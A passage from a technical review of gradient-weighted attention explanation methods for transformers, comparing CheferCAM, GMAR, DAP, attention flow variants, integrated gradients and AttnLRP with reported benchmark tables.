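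The gap between CheferCAM and Transformer Attribution is largest on DETR, a model trained to draw boxes around objects, not outlines. Chefer and colleagues turned the heatmap for each detected object into an outline and compared it with the true outline in 5,000 photographs. CheferCAM had an average precision of 13.1 out of 100, compared with 7.2 for Transformer Attribution, 5.6 for the last layer's attention weights and 0.1 for rollout. On large objects, CheferCAM scored 24.6 and Transformer Attribution 12.4.

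Both of those methods use attention gradients, so the gap reflects the new rules for cross-attention, not the benefit of gradients. CheferCAM scored 11.7 without the normalisation and 11.5 without the self-attention factors in the cross-attention rule. The absolute scores are low for such a lenient test, which accepted outlines with an overlap of 0.2 instead of the usual minimum of 0.5 and left out small objects. With a stricter threshold, CheferCAM did two to three times better than chance, and the other methods did only slightly better.

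*GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) extends the approach to robots by explaining Evo-1, a model that plans a robot arm's next 50 actions from camera images and an instruction. Evo-1 starts from random noise and refines the plan in 32 steps, attending to the images and the instruction at every step. GRAF-VLA computes clipped gradient-weighted attention for each step, weights the heads and layers by their gradients, and averages over the steps. It then combines the result with a CheferCAM-style map for the part of the model that processes the images and the instruction.

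Agrawal and colleagues hid the top 10 per cent of image patches while the robot worked and measured how often it completed its task. They compared GRAF-VLA with averaged attention weights from the early layers and with random patches:

| Patches hidden | Success on Meta-World (50 tasks) | Success on LIBERO (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.8% | 84.5% |
| Most attended in early layers | 35.4% | 41.5% |
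| Highest GRAF-VLA scores | 18.8% | 59.5% |

Lower success means the hidden patches mattered more. GRAF-VLA was clearly better on Meta-World, but plain attention was better on LIBERO. LIBERO has two cameras, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest the robot can use one view to make up for patches hidden in the other. They also tuned GRAF-VLA's settings for each set of tasks, but used the attention method with its published settings.

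### One gradient weight per head

GMAR (gradient-driven multi-head attention rollout) uses the gradient much more sparingly. Jo, Jang and Park (2025), in *GMAR*, give each head a single weight, which is the sum of the absolute values of its attention gradients divided by the same sum over all the heads:

w_h = Σ |∇A_h| / Σ_heads Σ |∇A_h|

Another version uses the square root of the sum of squares. GMAR multiplies each head's attention map by its weight and then carries the maps through the layers much as rollout does. Heads whose attention weights strongly affect the target output count for more, but the entries within each head keep their original proportions. In the two-layer example, each layer has only one head, so the gradient couldn't change anything and b would still come first. Absolute values remove the sign, so a head that strongly lowers the chosen class's score counts as much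 as one that strongly raises it.

Jo and colleagues tested GMAR on ViT-Large with Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes. GMAR had a deletion score of 10.62, compared with 12.17 for rollout (lower is better). The insertion score, which comes from adding the most relevant pixels to a blank image, was 12.15 for GMAR and 11.97 for rollout (higher is better). Grad-CAM did better than GMAR on deletion (10.09) but worse on insertion (10.75).

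Poolpol and colleagues did not find the same improvement in their main comparison on breast scans, where GMAR's deletion score was about 0.445, worse than rollout's 0.413. (Another table in the same paper gives 0.412 for what appears to be the same test.) Averaging GMAR's maps over the classes hardly changed its score, which is consistent with GMAR making little use of the target class.

### Multiplying by a heatmap at every layer

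The developers of GMAR found much the same when they tested it again for their next method. Decision-Aware Attention Propagation, or DAP, appeared in April 2026. Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, weight individual patches instead of heads:

1. Compute a Grad-CAM heatmap for the target class and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. This gives each patch j a number d_j. The classification token gets 1.
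2. At each layer, average the attention maps over the heads and add the identity matrix, as in rollout.
3. Multiply the entry for tokens i and j by d_i d_j, and rescale each row to sum to one.
4. Multiply the layers and read the classification token's row.

DAP is meant to favour connections between two patches that both matter to the class. But d_i appears in every entry of row i, so it cancels when the method rescales the row. Only d_j has an effect, as Jo and colleagues note. In practice, DAP is rollout with each token's incoming attention weighted towards the patches that Grad-CAM highlights.

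They tested it on 800 ImageNet photographs from 200 classes. In the table, class sensitivity compares the maps for the model's top two classes and is 0 when both maps rank the patches identically. The last column gives the share of the model's original confidence that remains when the input contains only the top 10 per cent of patches.

| Method | Deletion, ViT-B (lower is better) | Deletion, ViT-L (lower is better) | Class sensitivity, ViT-B | Confidence kept, ViT-B (higher is better) |
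|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.397 | 0.564 | 0.000 | 0.273 |
| GMAR | 0.396 | 0.565 | 0.000 | 0.273 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.309 | 0.609 | 0.027 | 0.437 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.248 | 0.383 | 0.262 | 0.570 |
| LeGrad | 0.242 | 0.343 | 0.146 | 0.648 |
| DAP | 0.249 | 0.398 | 0.259 | 0.633 |

GMAR performs almost identically to rollout here. DAP is much better than both, except on the smallest model, ViT-Tiny, where its deletion score of 0.200 was worse than rollout's 0.187. On deletion, DAP does no better than the Grad-CAM heatmap it starts from, and slightly worse on ViT-L, but it keeps more of the model's confidence than Grad-CAM on ViT-B.

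An ablation casts doubt on whether the repeated multiplication improves the final map much. Jo and colleagues ran ordinary rollout and multiplied the result by the Grad-CAM heatmap once, at the end. On ViT-B, this kept 0.629 of the confidence and had a class sensitivity of 0.252, compared with 0.633 and 0.259 for DAP. DAP had a large advantage on only one measure, the agreement between the maps at a method's intermediate layers and its own final map. A method can score well on that measure by applying the same heatmap at every layer, even if the heatmap is wrong.

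Transformer Attribution is supposed to separate classes, but its class sensitivity is low, at 0.027. A high score isn't necessarily better when the top two classes for a photograph are similar, as they often are. If they are two breeds of dog, for example, the same patches may well support both.

Grad-CAM's good results are more surprising, since it did much worse than rollout in the original tests by Chefer and colleagues. The difference may be partly because "Grad-CAM" refers to different methods when applied to transformers. It was designed for convolutional networks, and Chefer and colleagues adapted it by applying it to the last layer's attention maps. Poolpol and colleagues describe a version that uses the vectors of the image patches instead. In their test on breast scans, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 on deletion, the same as the rollout with gradients.

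## Tracing relevance as a maximum flow

Multiplying scores through many layers can shrink them to almost nothing. A route with a weight of 0.5 in each of 12 layers gets a score of about 0.0002. Maximum flow instead treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. The same route can carry 0.5 however many layers it crosses, because a chain of pipes can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe.

Abnar and Zuidema proposed this method, *attention flow*, together with rollout. Every token in every layer is a node, and edges connect it to the tokens in the layer below. Each edge's capacity is the attention weight, averaged over the heads and adjusted for the residual connection as in rollout. The flow through an edge can be anything from zero to its capacity, and whatever enters a node between the start and end of the flow must also leave it. An input token's score is the maximum flow from the classification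 token in the last layer to that input token.

### A bottleneck in a small graph

The earlier example with [CLS], "not" and "good" shows how maximum flow differs from rollout. After the adjustment for the residual connection, the pipes from [CLS] in the top layer have capacities of 0.6 to [CLS] and 0.4 to "good". In the layer below, [CLS] has pipes with capacities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to the three input tokens, and "good" has pipes with capacities of 0, 0.3 and 0.7.

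| Input token | Flow through [CLS] | Flow through "good" | Attention flow | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | min(0.6, 0.6) = 0.6 | min(0.4, 0) = 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| "not" | min(0.6, 0.2) = 0.2 | min(0.4, 0.3) = 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| "good" | min(0.6, 0.2) = 0.2 | min(0.4, 0.7) = 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 |

The pipe with capacity 0.4 is a bottleneck for the word "good". Widening the pipe below it from 0.7 to 1 would raise the rollout score but leave the flow unchanged. In this graph we can add up the flows along the routes because no two routes to the same token share a pipe. In deeper graphs, routes often share a pipe and have to divide its capacity, so finding the largest flow takes a maximum-flow algorithm.

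The flow scores are closer together than the rollout scores. Abnar and Zuidema saw the same in real models, where attention flow tended to mark a set of important tokens without separating them sharply. In their test on singular and plural verbs, attention flow from the last layer correlated with the effects of blanking out words about as well as rollout did (0.70 compared with 0.71). It correlated somewhat better than rollout with input gradients (0.61 compared with 0.54).

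Attention flow is still not computed for a particular output, and it can miss the token that decides a prediction. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "John is a good killer", which it rated negative with a probability of 0.89. Adding a smiling emoji changed the prediction to positive, with a probability of 0.59, but attention flow still ranked "killer" as the most important word and gave the emoji a low score. Some individual heads sent all their flow to the emoji, but averaging over the heads hid this.

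### Gradients as capacities

Generalized Attention Flow, which Azarkhalili and Libbrecht introduced in February 2025, keeps the pipes but offers three choices of capacity:

- the attention weights, averaged over the heads
- the attention gradients, clipped and then averaged
- gradient-weighted attention, clipped and then averaged.

The graph has one row of nodes for the input and one for the output of each layer. An extra source node feeds every token in the top row, and an extra target node collects the flow from every input token. For BERT-base with 128 tokens, the graph has 1,666 nodes and up to 196,608 edges between layers. The method finds one flow for the whole graph, and each input token's score is the amount that passes through it. Attention flow instead calculates each token's score separately.

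The ranking by flow, unlike CheferCAM's, doesn't depend on the units of the target output. Tripling the output triples every gradient-based capacity and therefore the maximum flow to each token, so the tokens stay in the same order.

However, the published formulas leave out the residual connection, which can also change the ranking. In the two-layer example used for CheferCAM, [CLS] had products of 0.6 for token a and 0.06 for token b in the second layer. In the first layer, token a had products of 0.1 for itself and 0.5 for token b, and token b's products were all zero. Generalized Attention Flow would assign 0.1 to token a and 0.5 to token b. But token a also keeps its own vector through the residual connection, which the graph doesn't include. If we add 1 to each token's capacity to itself and compute the two flows separately, token a gets 0.6 and token b gets 0.56.

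The source node also matters. A BERT classifier uses only the final vector of [CLS], so in the last layer, the attention gradients of all other tokens are exactly zero. Gradient-based capacities therefore block every route that doesn't start at [CLS]. Plain attention weights leave those routes open, so the flow includes information the classifier never uses. This gives the gradient versions an advantage that has little to do with choosing a particular class.

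### Choosing between equally good flows

Many different flows can reach the same maximum, so the maximum flow alone doesn't determine the scores. Suppose [CLS] has a single pipe of capacity 0.5 to a middle token, which has pipes of capacity 0.5 to each of two input tokens, a and b. The total flow can't exceed 0.5, but all of it could go to a, all to b, or half to each.

This also happens in practice. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht solved each flow problem twice, once with the pipes pointing from output to input and once with them reversed. The total flow was the same both times, but the scores differed for every sentence they tried.

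To get a single answer, they add a *log barrier* to the quantity they maximise:

F + μ Σₑ [ log fₑ + log(uₑ − fₑ) ]

Here F is the total flow, fₑ is the flow through pipe e, uₑ is the pipe's capacity, and μ is a small positive number. The logarithms fall towards minus infinity as a pipe becomes empty or full, so the best solution keeps every pipe partly full. The sum of logarithms is strictly concave (it curves downwards in every direction), so it has only one highest point. As μ approaches zero, the solution approaches one particular maximum flow.

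In the example, the barrier gives a and b 0.25 each, as symmetry requires. Suppose instead that b's pipe has a capacity of only 0.3. Any split that gives a between 0.2 and 0.5 is still a maximum flow. If we apply the barrier only to the pipes leading to a and b, and let μ go to zero, a gets about 0.32 and b about 0.18. Another reasonable rule, choosing the maximum flow with the smallest sum of squares, would give them 0.25 each. The barrier makes the scores reproducible, but whether a gets 0.32 or 0.25 depends on the rule we choose, not on the transformer.

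### How much the gradient adds

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested the three versions on BERT classifiers for five datasets. The table gives AOPC with the highest-ranked tokens masked first, so higher is better. AttCAT also uses token vectors, and partial LRP is a form of relevance propagation.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, attention weights | .371 | .313 | .398 | .388 | .352 |
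| Flow, clipped gradients | .412 | .491 | .396 | .421 | .366 |
| Flow, clipped products | .427 | .498 | .429 | .439 | .398 |
| Rollout | .322 | .354 | .260 | .304 | .249 |
| AttCAT | .405 | .371 | .431 | .427 | .387 |
| Partial LRP | .371 | .323 | .443 | .384 | .356 |

Most of the gain on the film reviews comes from the gradient. Replacing attention weights with clipped gradients accounts for .041 of the .056 improvement on SST-2 and .178 of the .185 on IMDB. But the gradient adds nothing by itself on Yelp, and it accounts for less than a third of the improvement on AG News. The attention weights also matter more when the lowest-ranked tokens are removed first. On SST-2, attention then scores .199, gradients .154 and their product .084 (lower is better), so multiplying the gradients by the attention weights helps more than replacing the weights with gradients did.

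The product version has the highest AOPC of the tested methods on every dataset except Yelp, where it scores .429, behind partial LRP at .443 and AttCAT at .431. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht suggest that slang and typing errors in Yelp reviews caused this result, but they didn't test this.

The product version's lead also depends on the measure. When they masked the top-ranked tokens and measured the classifier's F1 score instead of its confidence, the product version didn't come first on any of the five datasets. Lower F1 scores are better in this test. On Yelp, the average score fell to 0.70 with the product version and 0.62 with Transformer Attribution. On IMDB, the product version scored 0.46, just behind the gradient version at 0.45.

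*PR-XAI* (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, casts more doubt on how general the gradient's advantage is. It uses the same three sets of scores but replaces maximum flow with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. An imaginary walker moves between tokens in neighbouring layers, choosing connections in proportion to their scores and jumping to a random token 15 per cent of the time. The more often the walker visits a token, the higher that token's score.

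| Scores used | SST-2, flow | SST-2, PageRank | IMDB, flow | IMDB, PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | .371 | .372 | .313 | .361 |
| Clipped gradients | .412 | .365 | .491 | .355 |
| Clipped products | .427 | .412 | .498 | .380 |

With PageRank, gradients alone do slightly worse than attention weights on both datasets, and only the product of the two does better. So the large gain from gradients on IMDB depends on how the method combines the layers. *PR-XAI* doesn't compare PageRank with Generalized Attention Flow, but the two papers report identical figures for the other methods they both test. Generalized Attention Flow, the older method, is well ahead on IMDB (.498 to .380), while PageRank is slightly ahead on Yelp, Amazon and AG News.

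Azarkhalili and colleagues also attribute the problem on Yelp to the dataset, whose reviews often mix praise with complaints and use terms specific to restaurants and shops. Their results suggest that the model matters too, because with RoBERTa, another text model, the product version of PageRank had the highest AOPC on Yelp.

### Running cost and decoder models

Finding a maximum flow takes a lot of computation. Abnar and Zuidema report that computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens for attention flow and with the square for rollout, so doubling the length of a text multiplies it by about 16 for attention flow and by four for rollout. The solver for Generalized Attention Flow scales better than attention flow, with a theoretical bound that grows roughly with the number of tokens to the power 2.5, or nearly sixfold for each doubling.

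On one sentence of about a dozen words, the product version took 2.31 seconds, compared with 0.15 for rollout and 1.62 for Transformer Attribution. That is fast enough to be practical, but the test doesn't measure speed on long documents, and Azarkhalili and Libbrecht name the growing running time as the method's main limitation.

One remedy is to make the graph smaller. Metzger and colleagues suggest skipping or merging layers and grouping tokens. *FlowPrune* uses the *max-flow min-cut theorem* to remove weak connections and whole layers that contribute little. By this theorem, the largest flow equals the smallest total capacity that must be cut to separate the source from the target. Removing connections far from such a bottleneck often has little effect on the result. *FlowPrune* closely reproduced the original attention flow on the language model LLaMA and on LLaVA.

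Generalized Attention Flow works only with encoders, such as BERT, where every token can attend to every other. In a decoder, which generates text from left to right, more tokens can attend to early tokens than to later ones, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases the flow towards early tokens. Metzger and colleagues correct for position by rescaling the flows so that all tokens would score the same if all attention weights were equal. Even so, the first token had the largest flow in GPT-2 whatever the text. At least part of the bias therefore comes from the model's attention weights, not just the shape of the graph.

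### Are the scores Shapley values?

Several of these papers claim that flow scores have the theoretical advantage of being *Shapley values*. These come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. If the players join one at a time, a player's Shapley value is how much the payoff rises when that player joins, averaged over all possible orders of joining.

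In the example, a's pipe has a capacity of 0.5, b's has 0.3 and the shared pipe has 0.5. The payoff is the largest flow that can reach the tokens that have joined. If a joins first, it adds 0.5 and b then adds nothing. If b joins first, it adds 0.3 and a then adds 0.2. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 0.35 for a and 0.15 for b.

Shapley values add up to the full payoff, are equal for players who contribute equally, and are zero for a player who never changes the payoff. If the payoffs of two games are added together, each player's values are too. No other way of dividing the payoff has all four properties, which makes Shapley values attractive for explaining models.

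Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that the flow through each token is its Shapley value if all the tokens are in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow. Tokens in the same layer have no pipes between them, so they reasoned that blocking one token doesn't affect the flow through the others.

Metzger and colleagues pointed out that this is wrong, because tokens in the same layer can compete for a pipe elsewhere in the network. In the example, blocking b frees capacity that a can use, so the total flow stays at 0.5. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also objected that a game has only one set of Shapley values, while the same graph can have many maximum flows with different scores.

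They then used the log barrier to choose one flow and proved that its scores are Shapley values. But the barrier's scores in the example are about 0.32 and 0.18, not 0.35 and 0.15. The proof works because it uses a different payoff. It computes the flow once, with all the tokens present, and defines the payoff of any set S of tokens as the sum of their flows:

v(S) = Σ_{i∈S} fᵢ

Adding token i to any set then raises the payoff by exactly fᵢ, so the average rise, which is the token's Shapley value, is also fᵢ. This is true of *any* list of numbers. If we gave each token a random score and defined a set's payoff as the sum of its tokens' scores, the random scores would be Shapley values. The same construction works for a row of attention weights, even though Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claim to prove that unequal attention weights can't be Shapley values for any payoff.

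Metzger and colleagues use the same kind of payoff in their version, which computes a separate maximum flow for each token. They call the resulting link to Shapley values trivial.

The scores therefore add up to the total flow, not to the model's confidence, and a score of zero means only that no flow passes through the token. With clipped products, a token whose messages all count against the chosen class gets a score of zero, even though removing it could change the prediction considerably. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the total flow doesn't measure whether a prediction is correct, but they think it reflects the model's confidence.

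Shapley values explain the output only if the payoff comes from the model, for example its confidence when given only the tokens in S. Computing these values exactly requires running the model on every possible set of tokens, which takes over a million runs for a 20-token text. KernelSHAP estimates them from a sample of the sets. In Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's tests, it had AOPCs of .382 on SST-2 and .367 on IMDB, lower than those of the flow scores based on clipped products.

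## Correcting for gradients that hold only locally

Methods that add their scores, multiply them or compute a flow through them all start from the same attention gradient. This gradient describes the effect of a very small change to an attention weight, but an explanation requires the full effect of raising the weight from zero to its actual value.

The product of an attention weight and its gradient can be completely different from the weight's contribution to the output. Suppose the target output rises from 0 by 10 per unit of the weight until the weight reaches 0.3, and then stays at 3. If the actual weight is 0.6, a small change has no effect, so the gradient and the product are both 0. But setting the weight to 0 would lower the output by 3. This is *gradient saturation*, and a very confident softmax produces a milder form of it. The product can also be too large. If the output stays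 at 0 until the weight reaches 0.5 and then rises by 10 per unit, a weight of 0.6 contributes 1, but the product is 6.

Researchers have tried two remedies: averaging the gradient over a range of weights, and changing the rules of the backward pass.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced a general method called integrated gradients in 2017. It moves the input in a straight line from a reference point to its actual value and averages the gradient along the way. In the first example, the gradient is 10 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average is 5, and 0.6 × 5 gives the correct contribution of 3.

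Self-attention attribution, the method of Hao and colleagues, applies this to attention weights, one layer at a time. Let A stand for the attention maps of all the heads in a layer, and F(A) for the target output. The score matrix for head h is

Attr_h = A_h ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂A_h dα

In practice, the method scales the layer's attention weights by 1/20, 2/20 and so on up to 1, and computes the attention gradient each time. It then averages the 20 gradients and multiplies the average by the original weights. For a 128-token text, this takes about a second with BERT-base on one GPU.

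The scores in a layer add up to a meaningful total. As α grows, every weight in the layer grows in proportion to its actual value, so by the chain rule

dF(αA)/dα = Σ_h Σ_ij A_h,ij · ∂F(αA)/∂A_h,ij

Integrating both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 gives

F(A) − F(0) = the sum of all the scores in the layer

So the scores add up to the difference between the output with the layer's full attention and the output with none, though only approximately with 20 steps. Scores from a single gradient need not add up this way. For f = x₁x₂ with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, gradient times input gave each variable a score of 6, although the output is also 6. Along the path from zero, the average gradients are 1 and 1.5, so each variable gets 3.

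Hao and colleagues tested the path-based scores by removing heads from BERT. They rated each head by the largest score in its map, averaged over 200 examples, and compared this rating with the single-gradient estimate of Michel and colleagues. The two did about equally well on most of the tests. The clearest difference came on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With only 10 per cent of the heads left, accuracy was about 60 per cent with the path-based rating and about 40 per cent with the single-gradient estimate, compared with about a third for guessing. Averaging gradients along the path may not be the whole reason for the difference, because the path-based rating takes the largest entry in a map, while the older one takes the absolute value of a sum over the whole map.

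High scores can evidently also reveal patterns that a model relies on far too much. Hao and colleagues inserted the highest-scoring word pairs into other examples. Adding just "with" and "math" to the second sentence cut BERT's accuracy on MNLI's "entailment" examples from 82.87 to 0.8 per cent. However, they picked the strongest triggers from 3,000 examples and didn't compare them with triggers chosen using a single gradient.

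### Attribution trees

A layer has one score for every pair of tokens, which is too many to read. Hao and colleagues therefore condense the scores into an *attribution tree*, which aims for a high total score with few connections:

1. Add up the scores over the heads in each layer, and keep only connections that score above 40 per cent of the layer's highest.
2. Start the tree with the token whose connections to other tokens have the highest total over all layers.
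3. Go down through the layers. Whenever a token in the tree attends to one that isn't in it yet, add that token and the connection.
4. Connect every token in the tree to [CLS].

In one film review, the words "seldom has a movie so closely" feed into "has", and "the spirit of a man and his work" feeds into "spirit". Both groups then feed into "matched", which feeds into the classification token. Across film reviews, the connections in the trees get longer from layer to layer. On MNLI, they are mostly short in the first two layers and in layers 6 to 8, and longest in the top three. This pattern suggests that BERT processes each sentence before comparing the two.

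A tree can suggest that information travelled upwards through its connections but doesn't establish it, because each layer's scores come from scaling down that layer alone. If "has" scores highly as a source in one layer and as a destination in the layer below, the useful information at the upper connection may not be what arrived through the lower one.

### Transition Attention Maps

*Explaining Information Flow Inside Vision Transformers Using Markov Chain* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses averaged gradients differently. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next step depends only on the current position. Each row of an attention map sums to one, so we can read it as the probabilities of moving from one token to another. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel and colleagues, 2025) explains that multiplying the maps of successive layers amounts to chaining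 these processes together.

The method, called Transition Attention Maps, starts with the classification token's attention in the last layer, averaged over the heads. This gives a row of probabilities s. It then goes down through the layers and updates s with each layer's averaged attention map A:

s ← ½ s + ½ sA

The first half stands for the residual connection. Up to this point the method is almost the same as rollout, so the result is the same for every class. Yuan and colleagues bring in the gradient only at the end. They darken the image to black, brighten it again in 20 steps, and average the last layer's attention gradients for the chosen class over those steps. They then clip the average and multiply it by s.

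They compared versions of the method on ViT-base. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Overlap with outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 16.57 | 59.47 | – |
| Transformer Attribution | 14.23 | 60.02 | – |
| Transition Attention Maps, single gradient | 13.96 | 60.63 | 53.08 |
| Transition Attention Maps, averaged gradients | 13.07 | 61.92 | 58.54 |
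| Averaged gradients, last layer's attention only | 15.91 | 57.92 | 52.50 |
| Averaged gradients, without the lowest four layers | 12.77 | 63.23 | 63.37 |

Averaging the gradients helped on every measure. Following the attention down through the layers helped more on deletion and insertion, and stopping before the lowest four layers improved the results further.

However, the scores don't add up to a change in the output. Integrated gradients' scores do, because the method multiplies the average gradient by the change in the same quantity it varies along the path. Transition Attention Maps varies the brightness of the image but takes gradients with respect to attention weights and multiplies them by the walker's probabilities. The averaging therefore serves to reduce noise, and the improvement in the table is the evidence for it. Walker, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in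 *Explaining ViTs Using Information Flow* that transition matrices alone are not expressive enough to explain vision transformers accurately.

### Zero attention as a reference point

The result of path integration depends on where the path starts, and Hao and colleagues start from an unnatural state in which all of a layer's attention weights are zero. Halfway along their path, each row of weights sums to 0.5. Softmax rows always sum to 1, so the later layers receive vectors unlike any in training. The method averages gradients over 19 of these unnatural states and one real one.

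The starting point isn't neutral either, and Ouyang, Chen and Epps (2026) give two reasons in *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection*. If we scale one head at a time, the other heads in the layer still contribute at the starting point. The residual connection also carries the token vectors past the attention part, so the model can still make a confident prediction with no attention in that layer.

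Ouyang and colleagues describe self-attention attribution as scaling one head at a time, but the formula Hao and colleagues published scales all the heads in a layer together, which avoids the first problem. The residual connection is a problem in either case. Suppose a classifier gives its answer a probability of 0.95. If it still gives 0.90 with the attention in layer 3 switched off, the scores in layer 3 add up to 0.05. If it gives 0.40 with the attention in layer 12 switched off, the scores in layer 12 add up to 0.55. Both totals are correct, but they have different reference points, so a score of 0.02 in one layer isn't directly comparable with the same score in the other. The attribution tree nevertheless adds up scores from all the layers to choose its first token.

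Averaging doesn't solve the value-offset problem either, because the offset leaves F(A) the same but changes F(0).

Ouyang and colleagues avoid the difficulty by building a different model. Their classifier detects when people switch tasks from blinks, pupil changes and head movements recorded by smart glasses. It has a single attention head with no residual connection around it, so with zero attention it gives the same output for every input. This design is sensible for a small model that people want to explain, but using it for BERT would mean explaining a different model from the one in use.

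Another option is to vary the token vectors instead of the attention weights. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2023) moves the tokens entering the last block from a baseline to their actual values. The block recomputes its attention at every step, so each row of attention weights still sums to one. But shrinking the token vectors causes problems in the network's rescaling steps, as does shrinking the whole input.

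### Why normalisation breaks gradients

Those rescaling steps are called *layer normalisation*, or LayerNorm. At several points in the network, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token's vector from each entry, then divides by the standard deviation. This keeps the vectors at a steady size, but doubling a vector then barely changes the result.

A simplified version that divides a vector by its length shows the problem. The vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). If the target output is the first entry, 0.6, its gradient is 0.128 with respect to the 3 and −0.096 with respect to the 4. Gradient times input then gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero. The second entry gets a negative score only because raising it lengthens the vector, which shrinks the first entry of the output. If we treat the length as fixed at 5, the gradients are 0.2 and 0 and the scores are 0.6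 and 0, which fits the intuition that the 0.6 came from the 3.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived the general result for LayerNorm. If the scores after the step add up to R, the scores before it add up to

R · ε / (ε + variance)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and a typical ε of 0.000001, only about a millionth of the total gets through.

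Path integration is little help here. Along a path from zero, the normalised vector is almost the same at every step, and nearly all the change happens in a sudden jump next to zero, between the starting point and the first step. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, prove that for LayerNorm, the scores shrink to zero as ε does, for any fixed number of steps. On seven vision models, integrated gradients with 50 steps missed the output by 6.2 on average, compared with 8.3 for gradient times input. (Scaling only the attention weights, as Hao and colleagues do, largely avoids this, because the residual connection keeps the vectors from shrinking to zero.)

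### Treating attention weights as constants

Ali and colleagues therefore change the backward pass. When they compute gradients, they treat all the attention weights and the divisor in each LayerNorm step as constants. They then apply ordinary gradient times input. The change takes only a few extra calls to "detach" in code, and the method runs at least as fast as the ordinary version. They derive it from relevance propagation, which Chefer and colleagues also used for Transformer Attribution.

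Holding the attention weights constant is meant to avoid double counting. A token's vector affects a head's output both through its value, which is the content the head passes on, and through the queries and keys, which determine the weights. The head multiplies the weights by the values, so ordinary gradients can count their joint effect more than once, as in the x₁x₂ example.

It may seem that this method has nothing to do with gradient-weighted attention, since it stops the gradient at the attention weights. In fact it keeps the same product. With the weights fixed, token j affects the head's output only through its value vector, and gradient times input for that vector is, as before, the sum of column j in the map of gradient-weighted attention:

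Σ_i A_ij (g_i · v_j)

Ali and colleagues discard the next backward step, from the attention weights to the queries and keys that produced them. Their g_i also differs from the ordinary one because the gradient has passed through the modified steps in the layers above.

With the changed backward pass, following the score back from the value vector to the token's own vector also removes the value-offset problem, which path integration doesn't. The value vector is a matrix times the token's vector, plus a bias. Gradient times input assigns the bias's share of the score to the bias, not to the token. Adding the same offset to every value vector changes only that bias, so it can't alter the tokens' scores.

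Ali and colleagues tested each rule separately on text classifiers. In one test, they started with a text of blank tokens and restored the highest-scoring words first, measuring the probability of the correct class (higher is better). In the other, they removed the words with the smallest absolute scores first and measured the squared change in the output (lower is better).

| Method | Restoring, IMDB | Restoring, SST-2 | Removing, IMDB | Removing, SST-2 |
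|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheferCAM | .872 | .821 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| Gradient times input | .920 | .847 | 0.87 | 2.10 |
| The same, attention weights fixed | .911 | .855 | 0.77 | 2.02 |
| The same, LayerNorm divisor fixed | .935 | .907 | 0.69 | 1.78 |
| The same, both fixed | .939 | .908 | 0.65 | 1.56 |

Most of the improvement comes from holding the LayerNorm divisor constant, which gives .060 of the total gain of .061 in the restoring test on SST-2. Holding only the attention weights constant slightly worsened the result on IMDB. In the removal test on SST-2, however, adding this step to the LayerNorm rule lowered the error from 1.78 to 1.56.

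Scores that add up to the output may rank the inputs only slightly better than scores that don't. On a transformer that recognises handwritten digits, Ali and colleagues found that the sum of the ordinary gradient-times-input scores tended to fall as the model's output rose. Yet those scores did almost as well as the corrected ones in the restoring test, .942 compared with .948.

### Sharing relevance between weights and values

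Fixing the attention weights leaves out of the explanation any influence a token has by directing a head's attention to other tokens. For example, when a model answers a question about a long article, a word in the question may help the model find the right passage without contributing any content to the answer.

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, restore it. Their method passes relevance backward with a separate rule for each operation:

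- When a head multiplies attention weights by values, each side gets half of the relevance.
- In the softmax, the relevance passes back to the scores that went into it, and a constant term absorbs part of it. They justify this by noting that a softmax gives 1/N to each of N tokens even when all its inputs are zero.
- LayerNorm's division and the activation functions in the feed-forward part pass relevance back unchanged.

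The activation rule goes further than early implementations of Ali and colleagues' method. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that those implementations applied the special rules only inside the attention blocks.

Gradient-weighted attention appears here too. Dividing the relevance of each entry of a head's output by the entry itself gives a vector that plays the role of g_i. The relevance of an attention weight is then

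½ A_ij (g_i · v_j)

and the softmax rule turns it into half of the softmax input s_ij times its gradient, the quantity that compares a token's message with the average message in the row. AttnLRP therefore combines the message itself with the effect of choosing that message over others.

Achtibat and colleagues measured the area between two curves, one for removing the least relevant inputs first and the other for removing the most relevant first. Higher scores are better. The last column shows the share of questions where the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer. Llama 2 and Mixtral are language models.

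| Method | ViT-base, ImageNet | Llama 2, IMDB | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | .56 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | .68 |
| CheferCAM | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | .91 |
| Ali and colleagues' method | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | .50 |
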